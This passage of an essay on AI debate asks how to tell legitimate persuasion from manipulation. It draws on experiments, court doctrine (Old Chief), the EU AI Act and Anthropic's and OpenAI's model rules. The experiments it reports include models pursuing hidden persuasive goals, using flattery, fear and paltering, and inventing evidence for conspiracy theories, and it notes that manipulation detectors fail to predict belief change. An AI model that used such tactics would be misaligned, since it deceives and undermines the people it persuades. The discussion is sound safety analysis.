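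Tailoring would not be manipulative even if it had a large effect, because good teachers also adapt explanations to their students. In 2024, Costello and colleagues found that conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. According to Jones and Bergen, the researchers partly attributed this to the model's familiarity with obscure versions of these theories. A general rebuttal might not have addressed the specific claim that someone found convincing.

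Suppose the judge in the bridge debate is a nurse. One debater compares the crack in the girder to a bone fracture that is getting longer. The other reminds the nurse what crushed patients look like. Both remarks draw on the judge's occupation, so a ban on personal references would exclude both. The fracture comparison helps if it makes clear that the crack is growing, but misleads if the nurse concludes that the girder might heal. To tell good tailoring from bad, someone has to know what the nurse already understands and how steel behaves.

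### Packing in facts

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight ways of instructing a model to persuade. Telling it to emphasize facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the plain instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

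People seem to respond to evidence more than to psychological tricks, which is good news for debate, but the most persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. When told to emphasize information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. A listener in the fact-heavy conversations therefore heard roughly twice as many accurate claims and at least four times as many inaccurate ones.

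The researchers also tested the effect of favouring whatever persuades, as debate training does. They trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would move the listener most, and always used that reply. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason they persuade. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, its claims became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. People may give weight to anything that looks like a relevant fact, even if it is false.

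A rule against long lists of facts would therefore remove good evidence along with bad. Extra length raised the same difficulty in the detective debates. Hackenburg and colleagues could check the claims, but they had no answer key for the political issues to show how far anyone's opinion should have moved.

### Fear, guilt and hidden aims

The most direct test of emotional and covert influence is a Google DeepMind evaluation of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) build on El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy and define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They consider this process always harmful in itself, so they measure it separately from its outcome.

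The evaluation involved 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group read one-sided information cards. A second group talked with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option but was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. For a third group, the researchers also told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants restated their views and could act on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

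The table shows how many people changed sides among those who started out against the option that the cards or Gemini favoured. The percentages are based on the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Topic | Information cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

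The researchers used another AI model to look for eight manipulative cues in the conversations about public policy. This second model found at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet none of the four measures of belief and behaviour differed significantly between the two groups. Instructions to manipulate did affect beliefs or behaviour in the health conversations, but the researchers did not count cues there.

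Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. Gemini may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting, in which case the appeals did not cause the resistance.

The cues are also hard to recognize by form. The definition of an appeal to fear requires "excessive" negative emotions and exaggerated or invented dangers, so anyone applying it must judge how much fear the danger warrants. The definition of casting doubt on someone's environment has no such qualification and covers raising questions about the validity of information from other people or institutions. Taken literally, it would include a debater who correctly points out that the bridge inspector misread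 a gauge.

The AI model that detected cues agreed with expert labels on 95% of clear examples. On a harder set with many borderline cases, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. In a small check on the harder cases, experts and lay people agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict. More examples and better training for raters might help, but some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as excessive or unfair.

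Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether detecting manipulation predicts how much people change their minds. They had 1,035 people ask an AI model for everyday advice. Some of the models had hidden aims, which could be harmful, such as making a lonely user depend on the AI, or could support the user's well-being. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation and assessing persuasion did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed.

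The researchers call this result a critical disconnect in current safety work, but it is less surprising than that phrase suggests, because an attempt at manipulation can fail and an honest argument can change someone's mind completely. It is mainly a problem for designers who hoped to use a manipulation detector to estimate how far a debate had distorted a verdict.

Some evidence suggests that flattery helps persuade people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five answers with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success. This doesn't prove that the flattery persuaded people, because the adviser may have been quicker to praise those who were starting to agree.

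### True statements that mislead

A rule that debaters may make only accurate claims would be easy to defend, and research on conspiracy theories shows how much such a rule can do. AI models can reduce belief in these theories, and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to theories about current events. The models can also use the same abilities to increase belief in conspiracy theories.

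In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale in the first three of their four experiments.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
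| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading the theories as at weakening them. The instruction made it roughly two-thirds less effective at spreading them and had little effect on how well it weakened them. This strongly supports an accuracy rule, at least when the model can and does follow it. Part of the benefit came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it once it began to set out the facts.

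Belief still rose by 4.6 points in conversations under the rule. About 6% of the claims in favour of a theory were still false, so this was not a pure test of true statements, but belief also rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of those conversations. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A model can emphasize suggestive facts, leave out their context, or place two facts side by side so that they seem connected.

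They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion it supports. The thirty selected facts about the bridge are all locally true, but in formal models such selection can mislead even a judge who updates without error.

AI judges may be vulnerable to manipulation too. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that truthful evidence can be used to manipulate what AI agents believe. Designers therefore can't assume that replacing a human judge with a model will prevent manipulation.

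In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. Its developer had evidently made it much less willing to mislead people. Debate training, however, would reward even such a model for misleading the judge whenever that helped it win.

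### Persuasion without an opponent

None of these experiments had a rival AI system answer the persuader before a separate judge decided. Salvi and colleagues' participants argued back, but each was both arguing an assigned side and the target of persuasion. The results therefore show what can sway a judge who hears one side, but not how much of the effect a good reply would remove.

Costello and colleagues came closest to testing an opponent's reply. After the model with its safeguards removed argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the model's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it started. This is encouraging for debate, but the correction had advantages that an opponent would lack. It had the researchers' authority behind it, it came last, and nobody argued against it.

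Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this authority matters. When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, people learned whom to trust, following an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong adviser only 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time. In a debate, an opponent can say that a claim is false, but the judge still has to decide which debater to believe.

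Unlike Akbulut and colleagues' participants, debate judges know that both debaters are trying to win. That knowledge might make them more cautious, so a hidden aim could work less well in debate than in these experiments. But the risk could also be greater than the experiments suggest, because most of the AI systems had not been trained against the people they were trying to persuade.

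## How courts, regulators and AI companies draw the line

Experiments have not produced a filter that recognizes manipulation by its form, but some institutions have to set rules without one. Courts decide what juries may hear, and legislators and AI companies have written rules on how AI systems may influence people. None of them had an agreed theory of manipulation, so their rules help show how much theory a debate designer needs.

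### What a jury may hear

In an American jury trial, the trial judge decides which evidence reaches the jury, and the jury decides what happened. The judge in an AI debate therefore corresponds to the jury, and ordinary AI debate has no equivalent of the trial judge.

The *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) define evidence as relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and federal judges exclude irrelevant evidence. This test is close to Bayes' rule, and like Bayes' rule it would exclude the compliment in the bridge debate without any theory of manipulation.

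Rule 403 lets a court exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as misleading the jury, needless repetition or "unfair prejudice" substantially outweigh its value as proof. Almost all useful evidence hurts one side, so the important word is "unfair". The drafting committee explained "unfair prejudice" as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly an emotional one. It didn't define "undue" or "improper", which are also normative words.

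### The case of Old Chief

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) depended on what makes prejudice unfair. Prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief after a fracas that involved at least one gunshot. The charges included assault with a dangerous weapon, using a firearm in a crime of violence, and possessing a firearm despite an earlier felony conviction. For the possession charge, the prosecution had to prove the earlier conviction, which was for an assault that caused serious bodily injury.

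Old Chief offered to concede that he had a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and he wanted the jury to hear only that. The prosecutor insisted on showing the jury the court record, which named the victim, mentioned the serious injury and gave the five-year sentence. The trial judge allowed it, the jury convicted Old Chief on every count, and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

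The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. The majority agreed that the record was relevant, but worried that jurors would take the earlier assault as a sign that the defendant had committed the new one. They might even convict him because they thought a bad person deserved prison anyway. The majority quoted Justice Jackson's earlier explanation that courts exclude evidence of bad character because "it is said to weigh too much with the jury". On this view, the evidence deserves some weight but jurors give it too much, which is also how Noggle's trickery account would describe the fault.

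The majority compared the record with the available substitute, Old Chief's admission, to decide whether the risk was worth taking. Congress had banned gun possession after almost any felony, so it didn't matter which one he had committed. His admission proved everything the record could legitimately prove. The record added only the risk, so the trial judge should have excluded it.

The majority also reasoned that if courts assessed each piece of evidence alone, a party could choose the most prejudicial relevant version of every point. If the court excluded one, the party would offer a milder version, so it would lose nothing by trying. A debater in training would face the same incentive.

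Comparing substitutes would help in the bridge debate. The debater could give both percentages instead of only the 3%. Instead of mentioning the judge's daughter, the debater could say how many schoolchildren cross the bridge each day. The judge would learn as much about the danger to the public, without the emotional influence of thinking about one particular child. A gatekeeper could prefer these versions without calculating how much fear a 3% risk deserves.

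The photograph is harder to replace because its vividness may be part of its value. The majority in Old Chief accepted that vivid evidence often has legitimate force. Justice Souter wrote that "a syllogism is not a story," and concrete details can show jurors what an act meant to the people involved. Prosecutors may therefore normally choose which evidence to use to prove a crime, even if the defendant offers to concede part of the case. Old Chief won because his earlier conviction concerned his legal status and was not part of the story of the new crime.

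Excluding evidence can also backfire. The majority noted that jurors who notice a gap in a story may wonder what someone is keeping from them and hold it against the party they think responsible. A debate judge who saw that a filter had removed a statement might react similarly. Much of this reasoning rests on assumptions about how jurors think. *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda* (Lempert, 2001) discusses the research on real juries that the case calls for.

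Justice O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, complained that the majority never explained what was unfair about proving a required part of the charge. She asked whether the problem was the assault itself, the details about the victim, or the resemblance to the new charges, and whether a different felony would have been acceptable. She also thought jury instructions could prevent any misuse.

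In this case, the trial judge told jurors to consider the conviction only when deciding whether to believe Old Chief as a witness, although he had not testified. The majority pointed out that jurors who followed this instruction literally would have had to acquit him of the possession charge, because they could not have used the conviction to find that he was a felon.

### How courts manage without a definition

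The majority in *Old Chief* said that reasoning from bad character was certainly an improper basis for a verdict, but did not define the term, and limited its ruling to proof that a defendant is a felon. For other evidence of earlier crimes, the drafting committee wrote in its notes on Rule 404 that "[n]o mechanical solution is offered" and told courts to weigh the danger of prejudice against the value of the evidence.

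Trial judges therefore make most of these decisions case by case. Appeals courts intervene only when trial judges abuse their discretion, so reasonable judges can rule differently. Before 1997, federal appeals courts had split sharply over offers like Old Chief's, even though all were applying the same rule.

Legislators also help courts draw this line. The majority accepted that the name of the felony was relevant, but could say that jurors didn't need to know it because Congress had already decided which convictions count. A city could do the same for the bridge by deciding in advance that judges must give every child's safety equal weight. The daughter's name would then give the judge no legitimate reason beyond the number of children at risk. Without that decision, the gatekeeper would have to choose between treating the judge as a parent and as an impartial citizen.

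A court would probably avoid the choice by keeping this resident off the jury, since jurors should not have a personal stake in the case. Debate designers could likewise pick a judge from another city. That works for a question about a local bridge, but every possible judge has a stake in questions about how everyone should live.

The ban on using character to prove conduct also reflects values. The drafting committee wrote that the ban's basis "lies more in history and experience than in logic". It quoted a Californian law commission's warning that jurors may reward good people and punish bad ones whatever the evidence shows. The objection is partly that jurors will make mistakes and partly the moral one that people should answer for what they did, not for what they are like.

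### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI systems outright. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if several conditions hold together:

- the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- the person consequently makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made
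- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

The condition about what the person would otherwise have decided is the easiest to test. Researchers could run the bridge debate with and without each move and see whether the verdict changes. But the crack measurement may well change the verdict too, and it should. Researchers have to use the condition about informed decisions to separate the measurement from the framing, and that requires a view of what it means to be well informed about the bridge.

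The Act's bans began to apply in February 2025, before anyone had explained in detail where persuasion becomes manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) appeared two days later. A Commission official told reporters that the guidelines are not legally binding, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*.

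The European Commission's guidelines contrast the banned practices with "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects individual autonomy, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that a system that exploits vulnerabilities breaks the law only if it distorts behaviour beyond lawful persuasion.

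AI debaters can easily be transparent about their aims, because the judge knows that each is arguing to win. They are less likely to be transparent about their techniques, such as choosing a percentage because it sounds worse. Whether such a technique is legitimate then depends on what "respect for autonomy" means, and philosophers who disagree about manipulation will disagree about that too.

Law-firm commentary in Privacy World also reads the guidelines as covering only people who intend significant harm, and infers that hidden influence might be legal if it benefits the user. This reading of intent seems too narrow, since the Act's preamble does not require such intent if harm results from the practice. But the commentary is right that the ban does not cover influence without significant harm.

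Article 5 leaves a large gap for debate. Flattering the judge into closing a dangerous bridge would probably harm nobody, so Article 5 would allow it, but training would still reinforce the flattery. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also wouldn't cover exploiting the judge's love for a daughter, because that love doesn't come from age, disability or a social or economic situation. Debate designers can't ignore such small distortions, even though a regulator reasonably can.

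### Anthropic's rules for Claude

AI companies have gone further than the law in describing proper influence, because their models talk with people about almost everything. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the document that guides its Claude models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list.

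Two contributors to Anthropic's new document, *Claude's Constitution*, have also written about the ideal judge. Amanda Askell, its main author, earlier wrote with Geoffrey Irving about the human side of AI debate. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of many sections, has examined the limits of idealized values.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude defines manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may share evidence, provide demonstrations, give well-reasoned arguments, and appeal to emotions or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant". It may not offer bribes to make people believe something, or use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. A separate rule against deception prohibits Claude from creating false impressions through technically true statements, misleading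 framing or selective emphasis.

This list is better than a ban on emotion, because it permits fear that fits the danger. It also covers the thirty selected facts, which a rule requiring only accurate claims would miss. But applying it still requires judging what counts as "accurate", "relevant" and "well-reasoned". Someone unsure whether the photograph was a fair appeal to fear would still have to decide how relevant the collapse abroad was.

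Anthropic says that separating manipulation from respectful influence can be ethically complicated, and it leaves the details to Claude's understanding of human ethics. Its rule of thumb is that Claude should suspect itself of manipulation if it wouldn't be comfortable telling the person how it is trying to influence them, or if it expects they would be upset to find out.

Anthropic's honesty rules apply to sincere statements, not to statements that both parties understand as a performance, such as a persuasive essay a user requested. If designers assign Claude a side in a debate, its arguments for that side probably count as a performance, so it could leave out the facts that favour keeping the bridge open without breaking those rules. If each debater chooses its own answer, as in the original proposal for AI debate, its statements look more like sincere claims.

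### OpenAI's rules for GPT

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it rewrote on 29 October 2026. The spec now has five core values, including honesty, transparency and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Under the spec, models should help users make their own decisions.

The rewrite keeps an older prohibition on manipulation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stated that the company would not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or to undermine human autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in detail in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found these principles unchanged. In February 2025, OpenAI had also described its approach as "avoiding steering users with an agenda".

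The most useful new rule for debate restricts flattering a listener's opinions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask the model to adopt a perspective, but the model may not infer that request from a guess about what the person wants to hear. In one of OpenAI's examples, which Mowshowitz quotes, a user who has identified as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should present supporters' and critics' views without quietly slanting its answer.

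Designers who assign a debater a side have explicitly asked for one perspective. That allows the debater to argue for closure, but not to adjust its argument to please a judge who dislikes traffic. OpenAI has also added guidance on using personal context in proportion and with respect for privacy. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, as long as it states its assumptions and lets the person correct them. A debater following that example would have to tell the judge why it had brought up the daughter.

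OpenAI treats reflection differently from the definitions of an ideal judge. In its approach, a model should consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully, so it may help someone reconsider an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. By the same rule, a debater could remind the judge to think about other people's children, but couldn't declare that an ideal version of the judge had already voted for closure.

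The table shows how the courts' rules and both companies' rules would apply to the bridge debate. The verdicts are inferences, since none of these rules was written for AI debate.

| Move | Federal courts | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Crack measurement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| (b) Photograph | Depends on how similar the bridges are | Allowed if the fear is accurate and relevant | Allowed if the debater is open about the differences |
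| (c) The judge's daughter | Probably a reason to choose another judge | Allowed if relevant | Allowed in proportion, with the reason made visible |
| (d) Thirty selected facts | Mostly allowed, though the court may cut repetition | Forbidden if misleading, unless the debate is a performance | Allowed if designers asked for one side |
| (e) Compliment | Irrelevant | Forbidden if it exploits a liking for praise | Forbidden if insincere or manipulative |
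| (f) 3% framing | Allowed, but the opponent can restate it | Forbidden if misleading | Doubtful unless the debater gives both figures |

All three sets of rules are clear about the measurement and fairly clear about the compliment. Most of the other answers are conditional, much like the trickery account's verdicts. The rules differ most on the selected facts, because courts expect each side to leave facts out and the opponent to supply them. AI assistants normally have no opponent, so their developers have more reason to forbid selective use of facts.

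### Instructing a debate judge

A designer could adapt any of these methods into guidance for a debate judge. A list of permitted means is the easiest to write. Under such a list, the judge would ignore praise and bribes, and a separate program might remove the most obvious cases before the judge sees them. The list helps less with emotional appeals because the judge still has to decide which ones are relevant.

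Comparing substitutes, as in *Old Chief*, looks more promising. If one debater used the photograph, the opponent could object and propose a plain description of the same collapse. A gatekeeper would then decide whether the description left out anything the judge needed. Comparing two versions is often easier than measuring how manipulative one is, and the opponent has good reason to look for the mildest adequate version. But designers would have to test the gatekeeper as carefully as the judge, because the gatekeeper could also be manipulated.

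Examples can convey distinctions that are hard to put into words, as in the proposal to learn the boundary from marked cases. But a judge learns little from them if every answer is obvious. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the Model Spec's new examples for this reason, arguing that they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. *Old Chief* is a better example because both sides had a serious argument and the majority explained which differences mattered. A judge might learn more from a few dozen debates like that, with the decisions explained, than from thousands of easy ones.

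Anthropic's rule of thumb about disclosure could also be built into the debate. The opponent would state the purpose of a move, and the judge would ask whether knowing it changed how persuasive the move was. This would test what a particular judge objects to, which may differ from what makes the verdict wrong. A judge might resent learning that a debater had praised them to win a vote. But a judge who expects debaters to select facts may not mind hearing that they did, even though the selection still distorts the evidence. If a debater mentioned the judge's daughter, some parents would resent it as a ploy, while others would be grateful for the reminder.

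Anthropic's reasons for relying on Claude's judgment also apply poorly to debate. The company generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because judgment can adapt to new situations. It makes an exception where a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate Claude. Debate training gives debaters the same incentive to manipulate the judge, so Anthropic's reasoning favours giving a debate judge more fixed rules than Claude has.

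Models may not follow even clear guidance. OpenAI found that its models' rates of compliance with an earlier version of the Model Spec ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers, using each developer's own models to judge whether outputs followed that developer's published rules, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. A gap could mean that a model broke the rules or that the judging model misapplied them. Neither study measured verdicts in debates, but an AI judge would have to interpret written rules in much the same way.

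### A usable line or a theory left to others

On a hopeful reading of these rules, a usable line doesn't need a complete theory. Courts have applied Rule 403 since 1975 without a definition of "improper basis", and trials still reach verdicts. Anthropic similarly hopes that Claude can act ethically, as decent people do, without first settling what words like "goodness" mean. A debate designer could start with rules that almost everyone accepts, add hard cases as they arise, and let the opposing debater raise objections.

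The less hopeful interpretation is that the rules still depend on a theory, held by the people and models that apply them. Trial judges decide which reasons are improper, Claude decides which emotions are relevant, and European regulators will decide what respect for autonomy requires. If designers copied these rules, the gatekeeper or the judge would have to make the same decisions. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment written for governments, also treats separating manipulation from legitimate influence as difficult.

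Both interpretations fit the rules. A court can tolerate a vague standard partly because it has fixed questions, new jurors for each trial, and higher courts that correct some mistakes. Designers of AI debate could reproduce much of this by narrowing the question, rotating judges and reviewing disputed decisions. They would still have to decide value questions that no legislature had settled, such as how much a judge may favour a daughter.

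The greatest difference between a courtroom and an AI debate is how thoroughly an advocate can test the limits of what is allowed. A prosecutor argues a limited number of trials, usually before different jurors, and rarely learns which sentence persuaded them. An AI debater can practise on the same model judge many thousands of times, with a score after each attempt, until it finds the most alarming evidence the judge will allow. The Supreme Court's decision in *Old Chief* barred a similar strategy for one kind of evidence, after appeals courts had disagreed about it for years.
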